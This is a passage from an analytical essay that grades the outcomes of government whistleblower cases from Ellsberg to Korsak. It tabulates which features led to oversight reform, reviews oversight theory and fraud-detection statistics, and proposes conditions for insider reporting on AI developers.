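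Ellsberg first gave part of the study to Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the war. Fulbright asked the Pentagon for an official copy but did not get one, and he would not release a classified document on his own authority. Like Wyden four decades later, he had information that he could not use. Ellsberg then went to the New York Times, which began publishing on 13 June 1971. The government obtained a court order to stop publication, but on 30 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers.

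Three days after the first instalment of the Pentagon Papers appeared, the Senate rejected an amendment to set a date for withdrawal from Vietnam by 55–42, having rejected a similar one by 55–39 the year before. The next week it passed a softer amendment calling for withdrawal within nine months. Congress then weakened the clause, and Nixon declared when he signed the bill that it did not bind him. He had been withdrawing troops since 1969 and kept to his own timetable, and he bombed North Vietnam heavily in 1972. The last combat troops left in March 1973. The study also covered events only up to 1968, so Nixon could treat it as a record of his predecessors' conduct.

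The strongest evidence that Ellsberg's leak changed anything is its link to Watergate. After the leak, Nixon's aides set up a small team, nicknamed the Plumbers, to stop others. In September 1971 the team broke into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for damaging material. Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, who ran that burglary, also helped plan the Watergate break-in the following June, and the White House covered up the second crime partly to hide the first. But this link depended on Nixon's reaction, which no leaker could have planned, so it is weak evidence that disclosure works by informing overseers.

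The War Powers Resolution of November 1973 looks more like an oversight reform. It requires presidents to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. The Papers had documented the sort of deception the law's supporters complained about, but the House had passed a weaker version in November 1970, seven months before the leak, after Nixon sent troops into Cambodia without asking Congress. Watergate probably did more than the Papers to help Congress override Nixon's veto, which it did less than three weeks after he had the Watergate special prosecutor fired.

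Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. In May 1973 the judge dismissed the charges because of the government's misconduct, including the burglary. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. The disclosure earns a D for its effect on the war itself. The War Powers Resolution would earn it an A, but that law was mostly a result of Cambodia and Watergate.

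### Katharine Gun and the Iraq vote

In January 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, read an email in which an NSA official asked for help eavesdropping on United Nations delegations whose votes on invading Iraq were still in doubt. She gave a copy to a friend with press contacts, and the *Observer* printed it on 2 March.

Britain and the United States never obtained the resolution they wanted, and Gun's supporters give her some credit because the email she leaked embarrassed governments that might have voted yes. But France announced on 10 March that it would veto the resolution anyway, and the invasion began ten days later without one.

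GCHQ dismissed Gun, and prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which has no public interest defence. They dropped the case in February 2004, after her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the war. In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended adding such a defence, but Parliament has not added one.

### Thomas Tamm, Mark Klein and warrantless wiretapping

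Thomas Tamm was a lawyer in the Justice Department office that prepared applications to the FISA court, so he was well placed to notice when something bypassed the court. A few applications went through a separate process in which only the attorney general signed them and only the chief judge saw them. Colleagues said these cases came from "the program", and Tamm later said a supervisor had told him that it was probably illegal. He asked an acquaintance on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee about it, who would tell him nothing. In 2004 he called the New York Times from a pay phone.

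The newspaper had other sources, and it held the story for more than a year at the administration's request. On 16 December 2005 it reported that the NSA had been intercepting the international calls and emails of people inside the United States without warrants. The Gang of Eight already knew about the programme. One member, Senator Jay Rockefeller, had written to Vice President Cheney by hand in 2003 that he could not evaluate it because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers. Briefings under those rules gave Congress very little oversight.

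Mark Klein, a technician for AT&T in San Francisco, kept technical documents from his job. They described equipment that copied internet traffic passing through the building and sent the copy to a room that ordinary technicians could not enter. In January 2006, after he had retired, he took the documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that was preparing to sue AT&T. They gave the judge in that case specific evidence to consider, and in July he rejected the argument that the suit should be dismissed because it would expose state secrets. Dozens of similar suits against telephone companies were soon under way.

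Congress ended the lawsuits against the companies that had helped. In January 2007 the administration put the programme under the FISA court, but a few months later it asked for new legislation because it found the court's terms too narrow. The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 created Section 702, which allowed the collection to continue. The act also required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written government assurance that the programme was lawful. Supporters of this immunity argued that companies that had helped in good faith after a terrorist attack should not be held liable for the government's legal mistakes, and that others would refuse to help in the next emergency. A judge dismissed the cases in 2009.

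One can reasonably argue that disclosure worked here as it should. A president had acted alone, the public found out, and Congress wrote rules. A court now had to approve the procedures every year, and the government for the first time needed an individual court order to target an American abroad. The act also required the inspectors general to review the original programme. In 2009 they criticised the Justice Department for relying on a single lawyer for its first legal assessment.

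Most members of Congress had a poor idea of what they were authorising when they voted, which weakens the argument. They learned how widely the NSA used Section 702 only five years later, from Snowden. Immunity also ended the lawsuits, which had been the most likely way for the public to find out more. The case gets a C, with an A for the court's annual review.

Eighteen FBI agents searched Tamm's house in August 2007. The Justice Department closed his case in 2011 without charging him, but in 2016 a court publicly censured him for breaching his professional duties as a lawyer. Klein had already left his job when he made his disclosure, so he could not be fired for it.

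### Trailblazer and Thomas Drake

The investigation into the newspaper's sources also reached people who had used an official channel. In September 2002 three retired NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Pentagon inspector general's hotline, joined by Diane Roark, who monitored the NSA for the House intelligence committee. They said the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a system contractors were building to sift digital communications, when its own staff had already developed a cheaper one called ThinThread. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA executive, did not sign the complaint but gave the auditors evidence. A Daily Kos post supporting him called him a critical material witness.

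*Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems*, which the DoD Inspector General's auditors finished in December 2004, found the NSA to be "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the traffic available to analysts. The auditors also warned that the effort might produce a less capable system that took longer and cost more, according to *Inspector General’s Report Backs NSA Whistleblower’s Allegations of Waste* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that obtained the audit through a freedom of information request.

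An inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The NSA rejected two of the six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Its director replied that leading experts had assessed the situation and that he was confident in the agency's course. The audit stayed classified until 2011, when the public saw a heavily redacted version. Many interviewees had asked the auditors not to identify them because they feared reprisals.

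They had reason to worry. FBI agents looking for the source of the wiretapping story searched the homes of all four complainants in July 2007 and Drake's home in November. None of the five was the source. The audit's opening pages include a hotline advertisement with the promise that "the identity of each writer and caller is fully protected". John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, alleged in 2016 that colleagues there had helped investigators identify Drake and had destroyed records that might have helped his defence.

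From 2006 Drake also gave a *Baltimore Sun* reporter information about Trailblazer that he said was unclassified. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts, most for keeping classified documents or lying to investigators. He faced up to 35 years in prison. According to POGO, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents connected to his help with the audit. The case collapsed in June 2011. Drake pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour of exceeding his authorised use of a computer, and the judge gave him a year's probation. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

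The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, three years before the system was due to begin operating. If the audit caused that, the case deserves a B. The timing fits, but the programme's cost overrun is a simpler explanation. In April 2005 the NSA's director told the Senate that the programme was running hundreds of millions of dollars over its estimates, and he would have had to explain that even without a hotline complaint. The agency did not switch to ThinThread. The grade is a D with a possible B, and the D matters more for anyone designing a reporting channel. The auditors confirmed much of the complaint, but that did not protect the people who had made it.

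### Chelsea Manning and the insider-threat programme

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 700,000 military and diplomatic files in early 2010 and gave them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. The files included about 250,000 diplomatic cables, field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Reuters had been asking for the video for more than two years. The Iraq reports recorded many civilian deaths that had never appeared in public counts. Manning later said she had first approached the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

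Few legislators took up the civilian deaths, and no new law on the conduct of either war followed. Manning's defenders point instead to events in Iraq. While Iraq and the United States were negotiating over whether American troops could stay past 2011, a leaked cable revived an allegation that US soldiers had executed Iraqi civilians in 2006. The Iraqi government reopened its inquiry and refused to give the troops legal immunity, and the troops left. The cable surely made immunity harder to grant. But the two governments had agreed on the departure date in 2008, and immunity was so unpopular in Iraq that its parliament would probably have refused it anyway.

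The clearest consequence was an executive order on the security of classified networks, which President Obama signed in October 2011. It required each agency that handled classified information on computers to set up a programme to detect insider threats, and it created a national task force to write the standards. The 2012 standards called for monitoring users' activity on classified networks and training staff to recognise and report colleagues' suspicious behaviour. The order forbade agencies to use these programmes against lawful whistleblowing, but an employee whose computer use is constantly monitored might reasonably doubt that this would help.

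The government had a legitimate reason to act, since no analyst in Baghdad needed access to a quarter of a million cables. But the new controls were slow to work. Snowden copied his documents after the order came into force, and the NSA then promised to tighten its systems again. The Pentagon inspector general examined 7 of the 40 measures in this second effort and found that they "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing insider threats, according to Federal Times. For example, the agency had failed to cut the number of users with privileged access.

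A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years, the longest sentence anyone has received for a leak to the press. Obama commuted it in 2017, after she had served about seven years. Officials had warned that the files would get informants killed. In late 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates called the consequences for foreign policy fairly modest, and the general who led the Pentagon's review testified at her sentencing that he knew of no one killed because the files had named them. The leak still exposed Afghans who had helped US forces to a risk they had not agreed to, and its grade is a D.

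### Daniel Hale and the counting of civilian deaths

Daniel Hale had helped locate targets for American drones as an Air Force analyst. He began talking to a reporter in April 2013, according to the Justice Department's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison*. He later worked as a contractor at the agency that analyses satellite and aerial imagery, where he printed 23 documents unrelated to his job and passed on at least 17. Eleven of the published documents were marked Secret or Top Secret. The government implied that the recipient was The Intercept, a news site that published a collection of drone documents in October 2015. The Intercept has declined to comment on its sources.

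The most revealing figures came from Haymaker, a campaign of raids and airstrikes in north-eastern Afghanistan. During five months of 2012, the campaign's 27 airstrikes killed 155 people, all labelled enemies killed in action, and only 19 "jackpots", the individuals the missions were looking for. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* reproduced the military's table, which gave the airstrikes a success rate of 70%. That is 19 jackpots divided by 27 strikes, so the rate would have been the same if the strikes had killed twice as many other people. A legislator who heard only that 70% of strikes succeeded would not have known that the figure left out those other deaths.

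The figures do not show how many civilians died. A person who was not the target may still have been a fighter, and the documents seldom show whether that was the case. The Intercept's source said the military counted dead men of fighting age as enemies unless evidence proved otherwise.

Less than nine months after publication, President Obama issued *Executive Order 13732* (White House, 2016). Section 3 required the Director of National Intelligence to publish, every May, the number of strikes against terrorist targets outside war zones and the number of combatants and non-combatants killed. The director also had to explain the general reasons for any gap between these figures and credible outside counts. The first official figure was 64 to 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015. *U.S. Reveals Death Toll From Airstrikes Outside War Zones* (Savage and Shane, 2016) gave independent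 estimates of 200 to 800, and the highest figure in *Obama reveals how many civilians died in U.S. drone attacks* (PBS, 2016) was 1,100.

Hale's leak may have added to the pressure for the order, but the annual reports it required would not have included the facts he had exposed. Afghanistan counted as an area of active hostilities, so the reports would have left out Haymaker altogether. They also had to count only combatants and civilians, which would not have revealed how many of the dead were the people the military had meant to kill. Although the order came after the leak, a senior official told Savage and Shane that Obama wanted it as a coda to limits on drone strikes that he had set in May 2013, long before Hale's documents appeared.

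Savage and Shane noted at the time that a later president could cancel the reform. The Trump administration ignored the May 2018 deadline (Fortune, 2019), and in March 2019 the President revoked section 3 of the 2016 order with *Executive Order 13862* (White House, 2019), leaving the rest in force. The White House pointed out that Congress already required an annual Pentagon report on civilian casualties, which had to be public unless the Defense Secretary certified that publishing it would threaten national security. An analyst quoted by Military Times (2019) worried that the administration could use such exceptions to withhold figures. The Pentagon report also covers only military operations, whereas most drone strikes outside war zones under Obama were CIA operations in Pakistan.

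Hale's defenders also cite his leak of the government's unclassified but secret rulebook for putting people on terrorist watchlists. Betsy Reed, editor-in-chief of The Intercept, credited the rulebook with dozens of legal actions and important court victories in a statement the site printed (The Intercept, 2021). The rulebook did give plaintiffs the criteria they were trying to challenge. In the best-known case, though, an appeals court in 2021 reversed a federal judge's 2019 ruling that the watchlist violated the right to due process, and the watchlist still exists.

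Hale pleaded guilty under the Espionage Act, and in July 2021 a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. RCFP, a group that defends press freedom, counted this as the fourth-longest sentence in such cases in *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*. Prosecutors relied on secret evidence that the Islamic State had circulated the documents. A former senior CIA official swore that the disclosure had posed no substantial risk, reasoning that an enemy who gains an advantage from a secret does not advertise it. The prosecutor answered that nobody could know how adversaries might yet use the material, but that is true of any leak, so it is little evidence that this one was dangerous.

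The judge told Hale that he "could have been a whistleblower" without taking documents. Pyle largely did without them in 1970, but he had a senator ready to press the Army with precise questions. Without documents, Hale would have had only his word against an official success rate of 70%.

Drone strikes continued, so the leak itself gets a D. The 2016 reporting duty is an A (R) that owes little to him.

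### The civilian-harm plan of 2022

In August 2022 the Pentagon issued a much broader plan, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. Its 11 objectives and 133 actions included creating a centre of expertise, placing specialists in the regional commands and building a single database of incidents. Congress had already required a policy on civilian casualties, and it also wrote the centre into law.

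Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer, can fairly claim some of the credit for the plan. He had reported a 2019 airstrike at Baghuz in Syria as a possible war crime, and when the Pentagon's own channels produced no proper investigation, he wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The *New York Times* published the story in November 2021. The Defense Secretary ordered a new review of the strike, and two months later he ordered the plan. The review found no violation of the law of war. The Pentagon was also under pressure from other sources. A drone strike had killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, and journalists had been investigating other strikes for years. The plan also drew on nine studies by RAND and military bodies, the earliest from April 2013.

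The Pentagon's inspector general began an evaluation at the end of 2024 without waiting for a complaint. Its May 2026 report found that by February 2025 the department had made real progress on all 11 objectives and had largely finished about half of them, but it had fully met none by the September 2025 deadline (DoD Inspector General, 2026). Some of the delay had ordinary bureaucratic causes. Fourteen offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024, when it last met.

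In February 2025, the Army secretary and the acting head of Pentagon policy each proposed cutting or eliminating the centre. By April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had still announced no decision, but the Army had stopped funding the database, specialists had left or moved to other jobs, and one regional command had largely given up its work on civilian harm by March 2025. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the centre. The evaluators concluded that the department might no longer be complying with the policy the law requires it to have, and recommended that it write a plan for complying. The policy chief declined, arguing that the department had appointed the required official, that the centre still had full-time staff and that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

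At a hearing, Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leadership, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called the evaluation a "whitewash" that played down the damage, The Intercept (2026) reported. Just Security, a site that covers national security law, noted doubts about the independence of the inspector general's office, since the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general. The policy office had also refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress.

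Insiders supplied some of the information missing from the evaluation. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports, based on officials' accounts and an internal memo, that Hegseth polled the senior commanders in early 2025 on three ways of shrinking the programme. Nine chose the option that kept the most of it, and two refused all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets. The evaluators had recorded similar worries from staff officers, but their published findings do not mention the poll. Overseers could now see that the department had acted against the advice of its own commanders, who thought the programme was useful for fighting, while Hegseth thought it was a distraction.

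The loss of the database had practical consequences. On the day the evaluation came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon had meanwhile developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work.

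The annual casualty report has lasted better, probably because Congress required it by law. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but the count excluded its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, found that the military had still not accounted for dozens of other victims.

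By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration of the programme. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the next month the Pentagon sent no delegation to a meeting in Belgium of the multinational group on protecting civilians that the United States had helped to found. The plan rates an A (R) for now. The law still requires the centre, so the department could rebuild it without a new law.

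## What the case histories can and cannot explain

The disclosures from Pyle to Korsak make fifteen cases, if one counts Snowden's three programmes separately and treats Tamm and Klein as one. The table lists them roughly from most reform to least, with six features that might explain the difference:

- Evidence: whether the insider supplied documents or only an account.
- Power to compel: whether the information reached a body with subpoena power or an equivalent right to see secret files. "Later" means that such a body took the matter up after the press did.
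- Unlawful: whether the conduct broke rules already in force.
- Domestic victims: whether it harmed people in the insider's own country who could complain to their representatives.
- Expiring law: whether a law about to lapse forced the legislature to vote.
- Corroborated: whether an investigator, a court or another insider confirmed the substance, beyond the fact that the documents were genuine.

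| Case | Grade | Evidence | Power to compel | Unlawful | Domestic victims | Expiring law | Corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyle, Army surveillance | A, B, D | Testimony | Threatened | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hersh's sources, CIA | A, B | Testimony | Later | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Snowden, US phone records | A, B | Documents | Later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fitzgerald, C-5A | A | Testimony | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
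| Burton, Bradley | A | Documents | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Darby, Abu Ghraib | B | Documents | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Snowden, Britain | A, C | Documents | Later | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tamm and Klein, wiretapping | A, C | Both | Later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Korsak, civilian harm | A (R) | Testimony | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Partly |
| Snowden, Section 702 | C | Documents | Later | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
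| Drake and others, Trailblazer | D, perhaps B | Both | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ellsberg, Vietnam | D | Documents | Unused | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gun, UN eavesdropping | D | Documents | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Manning, war files | D | Documents | No | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Hale, drone strikes | D | Documents | No | No | No | No | No |

### Which features go with reform

The power to compel evidence best distinguishes the cases at the top from those at the bottom. All nine at the top reached a body that had this power or, in Ervin's case, could credibly threaten to get it. In the bottom four, no such body used its powers. Fulbright's committee could have tried to subpoena the Pentagon study, but he only asked for a copy. The exceptions are Trailblazer, where the auditors could only recommend changes, and Section 702, where the oversight board approved the core of the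 programme.

Disclosures were corroborated in almost the same cases where some body could demand the files, because that body is usually the one that confirms the story. The two columns are therefore better treated as one condition than as two pieces of evidence.

Documents mattered less than one might expect. All four cases that began with testimony alone earned an A, although one of those reforms is now largely reversed, and every case whose highest grade was a C or D involved documents. A senator who can obtain files may need only a tip. A less encouraging explanation is that insiders who have no documents and whom nobody believes leave no trace, so their cases could not appear in the table.

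Illegality helped bring about reform but was not necessary for it. The four clearly unlawful practices all led to some reform, though Congress legalised most of the warrantless wiretapping. (The Bush administration disputed that the wiretapping was unlawful; the table follows the text of FISA.) Fitzgerald exposed a cost overrun and Burton a misleading test. Neither was plainly illegal, but both disclosures led Congress to impose new reporting duties.

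An expiring law leads to a vote but does not determine the outcome. All four cases that involved an expiring law concern surveillance, and they include every C in the table. The wiretapping case counts because Congress first legalised the programme in August 2007 with a temporary act that lasted about six months, so it had to return to the subject in 2008. Britain's 2014 stopgap law on data retention was due to expire at the end of 2016, and Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act that year.

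The pressure also depends on whether collection stops when the law lapses. The court orders for phone records ran for about 90 days at a time, and the NSA had to stop collecting them when Section 215 expired in 2015. Collection continued after Section 702 lapsed, and a month later Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that Congress appeared to be in no rush to act.

The 2024 deadline had a larger effect. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 that year, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). It also put the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into statute. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters and critics of the law disagree about what the figures show.

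Annual defence bills create a similar deadline without a sunset clause. Congress attached the 1986 live-fire testing law and the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 to such bills, which the Pentagon needed and the President was unlikely to veto.

### Fire alarms, patrols and shocks

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) sets out a well-known theory of which failures legislators bother to correct. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, since other people do the searching and legislators hear about the violations that somebody minds. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight*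 (2016), citing the political scientist Morris Fiorina, makes the related argument that routine oversight takes time and effort and brings members little reward at elections.

If this is right, legislators should respond most to victims who vote, and the table fits that fairly well. Six of the seven cases with domestic victims earned an A, while only two of the seven without them led to a reform that has lasted. In one of those two, Darby's, the victims were Iraqi prisoners with no vote, though the photographs shamed American legislators. In the other, Fitzgerald's, the losers were taxpayers in general. Ellsberg's is the one case with domestic victims that did not earn an A. Hundreds of thousands of American families had a direct stake in the Vietnam War, and the Senate still voted down a withdrawal date.

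The theory is weak where secrecy is involved, because it assumes that people know they have been harmed. Hall and Miler (2008), who studied when legislators intervene in agency decisions, summarised McCubbins and Schwartz as holding that aggrieved groups will "invariably" sound an alarm. The people on the Army's punch cards could not have sounded one. In *Governing in the Absence of Angels* (2003), the political scientist Loch Johnson noted that intelligence has few interest groups and is hard for reporters to cover, so outside alarms are rare. An insider who discloses harm does the job that interest groups do elsewhere.

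Johnson also found roughly three years' worth of intense reactive investigation between 1975 and 2003, against twenty-eight years in which oversight depended on the few committee members who did routine patrolling. This patrolling missed the Iran-Contra affair, in which White House staff secretly ran and financed covert operations in Nicaragua after Congress had restricted them. The conscientious leaders of both intelligence committees asked about the rumours but accepted the denials. A Middle Eastern newspaper exposed the affair in 1986. Johnson advised later overseers to question such officials under oath and still check their answers.

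From this record he developed the "shock" theory of intelligence oversight. As Lawfare describes it, a scandal or failure sets off a short, well-publicised investigation and perhaps new law. Overseers then monitor the agencies intensively until attention drifts and another scandal restarts the cycle. Bakir (2016), in *Political-intelligence elites, Strategic Political Communication and the press*, accepts this account and adds that dramatic disclosures followed by legislation are rare.

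Much of the record fits the pattern of reforms that follow a scandal and weaken as interest fades, from the secret bypassing of FISA in 2001 to the decline of the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan. The live-fire law fits badly. It grew out of an argument about test conditions that was never a scandal on the scale of 1974, yet it has lasted four decades, probably because it requires a report on each new weapon whether or not any member of Congress is still interested.

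The theory also leaves open how large a shock has to be. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2017) found that, across many topics, an additional news story did more to draw congressional hearings when it came during a "media storm", a sudden surge of coverage. Timing matters too. *Scandal potential* (2021) sets out a theory in which thinly supported allegations can become scandals when the political climate is hostile, while well-supported ones fail to become scandals when it is friendly. Hersh published four months after Nixon resigned, and it seems unlikely that the same article would have led to two select committees in 1965.

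### Which leaks governments tolerate, and who judges them

*The Leaky Leviathan*, by law professor David Pozen (2013), examined leaks from the government's side and found that the United States had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the press in 96 years, eight of them under Obama. Punishment inside the agencies was also rare. Congressional auditors who reviewed 68 Defense Department leak investigations from 1975 to 1982 found no sign that anyone had lost a position of trust.

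Pozen argues that the government tolerates some leaks because leaking is useful to the people who could stop it. Senior officials plant stories, and many more disclosures are half-authorised, which he calls "pleaks". If the government punished every unauthorised leak, readers would work out that any story whose source went unpunished was a plant. The government therefore has to leave some real leakers unpunished.

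In a reply, *Creaky Leviathan*, the political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) doubted that the tolerance is deliberate. He argued that if the Justice Department routinely subpoenaed reporters, sources would take their documents to publishers abroad, as Snowden did. Lie detectors are unreliable, and presidents who pursue leakers get bad publicity.

The table cannot settle that dispute, but it is relevant to its implications. None of the five Americans the government charged (Ellsberg, Drake, Manning, Snowden and Hale) was serving the purposes of anyone in power. If Pozen is right, a steady flow of leaks is poor evidence that overseers are well informed, because they will hear much more of what some senior official wants known than of what every senior official would prefer to keep quiet.

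Sagar also doubted that anyone can tell whether leaks serve the public interest, because secrecy hides the damage, as it does in Snowden's case. He pointed out that selective disclosures of classified information helped bring about the intervention in Vietnam and the invasion of Iraq. Leakers may be wrong, or may be using the press. Sagar therefore wanted to judge each disclosure against a moral threshold, praising those that reveal serious moral or legal wrongdoing and criticizing or even punishing those that reveal secrets without wrongdoing.

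Hersh's sources pass that test easily, and most of Manning's diplomatic cables fail it. The test works less well when nobody has done anything wrong to create the hazard, as when an engineer finds an alarming result in a lawful system. It also matters less when the insider goes to someone who can investigate in confidence. Darby, for example, had to decide only whether criminal investigators should see the photographs, not whether the world should.

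### What the table leaves out

Fifteen cases are very few when six features, even if each is just present or absent, can combine in 64 ways. The cases are also not independent, since Snowden supplies three of them and the law that resolved the wiretapping case created the programme he exposed. Anyone who fills in the columns already knows how each case ended. A single changed entry can matter. For example, if the audit really did end Trailblazer, one of the two exceptions on the power to compel disappears. The grades also miss informal effects, such as an agency quietly changing course after a hearing. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight has a significant and underrated influence on how agencies behave.

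A larger problem is that these cases are famous. Cases become famous because they lead to a law or a prison sentence, and nearly all of these reached a newspaper. Complaints that went nowhere are missing, as are those that an agency accepted and resolved without publicity. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

One recent complaint nearly stayed hidden. In May 2025 a whistleblower filed an "urgent concern" about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. Senator Mark Warner's office reported in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026) that the Gang of Eight did not receive it until 2 February 2026, in heavily redacted form. The administration then withheld the intelligence report behind the complaint, citing executive privilege. By late February the complainant still had no instructions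 for contacting the committees securely, which the law requires even when the inspector general does not find a complaint credible.

Klepper (2026) reported in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* that Gabbard's office denied doing so. According to KRDO, the inspector general called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a case. KRDO also noted that the Wall Street Journal had first revealed the complaint's existence. Without that story, the public might not have heard of the complaint.

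Some reforms were already under way before the disclosure. The clearest example is the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which required the President to approve each covert CIA operation personally and report it to Congress. Its sponsors were responding to earlier reports about CIA operations in Chile, and Ford signed it on 30 December 1974, eight days after Hersh's article appeared. Histories often list it among the article's results. It is similarly unclear whether disclosures led to the War Powers Resolution and Obama's order on drone strikes.

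Watergate is a rival explanation for many of the 1970s reforms. The Privacy Act, the intelligence committees, FISA and the Civil Service Reform Act all date from 1974 to 1978, when voters distrusted the executive branch and Congress wanted to restrain it. Excluding every reform from those years, as a test, leaves five: the Pentagon's cost reports from 1969, the live-fire law, the Detainee Treatment Act, the USA FREEDOM Act and Britain's 2016 act. In all five, a body that could demand evidence had taken up the matter. All but the cost reports also came from a legislature that was voting on a bill the government needed. Only three involved domestic victims, which makes that feature look weaker than it did with the 1970s reforms included.

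### Three conditions to check against AI cases

Two conditions hold up reasonably well against these objections. A third, which concerns whether a reform lasts, is supported by fewer cases. Meeting the conditions does not guarantee reform, since legislators may knowingly keep the programme, as they did with Section 702. The conditions are worded to apply to companies as well as agencies.

1. The information reached a body that could demand further records without the organisation's consent, and that body confirmed the main claim. A news story or an open letter does not meet this condition, and neither does a test by a third-party evaluator whose access the company can end.
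2. After the confirmation, somebody had to decide whether to give the organisation something it needed, such as money, a contract, a licence or a renewed legal power, and could attach conditions to it. An auditor who can only recommend changes does not meet this condition.
3. The change went into a statute that requires regular reports to a named recipient. The live-fire tests and the Pentagon's annual casualty report have this protection. Obama's reporting order did not, so his successor could revoke it. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the order is a safety policy that the company can rewrite.

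## Numbers from established reporting programmes

Long-running reporting programmes are a better guide than famous cases to how often insiders' tips are true and how much they add to what an overseer would have found anyway. The best data concern corporate fraud, where researchers can count the cases and estimate the monetary value of each. Nuclear power and aviation offer fewer statistics, but their programmes look more like one an AI regulator might run.

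### Who finds fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, because law firms sue almost automatically when bad news makes a share price drop sharply, and removed the weak ones. They then read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud.

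Employees brought the fraud to light in 17% of the cases. The media and industry regulators each accounted for 13%, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, for 7%. Dyck and colleagues were strict about whom they credited. They attributed the Enron case to a Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, because the story was already coming out when she spoke. They acknowledged that employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts in their data, so 17% could be too low.

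A more widely repeated claim is that tips reveal about 40% of fraud and internal audits about 16.5%. These figures match the 2016 *Report to the Nations* from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which gave 39.1% for tips and 16.5% for internal audit. The association asked its members to describe the largest fraud each had recently investigated, and analysed 2,410 cases. Most involved employees stealing from their employers. A little over half of the tips came from other employees, and the rest came from customers, suppliers, anonymous sources and others. Employees' tips therefore exposed roughly a fifth of the cases, which is close to what Dyck and colleagues found with a completely different method.

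Neither figure is a share of all fraud, since nobody can survey the frauds that remain hidden. The National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of Rewards* cites a 2007 PricewaterhouseCoopers study for its claim that whistleblowers exposed 43% of frauds and auditors 19%, and those figures also cover only detected fraud. Most detected fraud came to light without a whistleblower. This matters to an AI regulator because many of the other routes depend on published accounts, share prices and outside analysts, which reveal little about a model used only internally.

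### What a tip adds to a case

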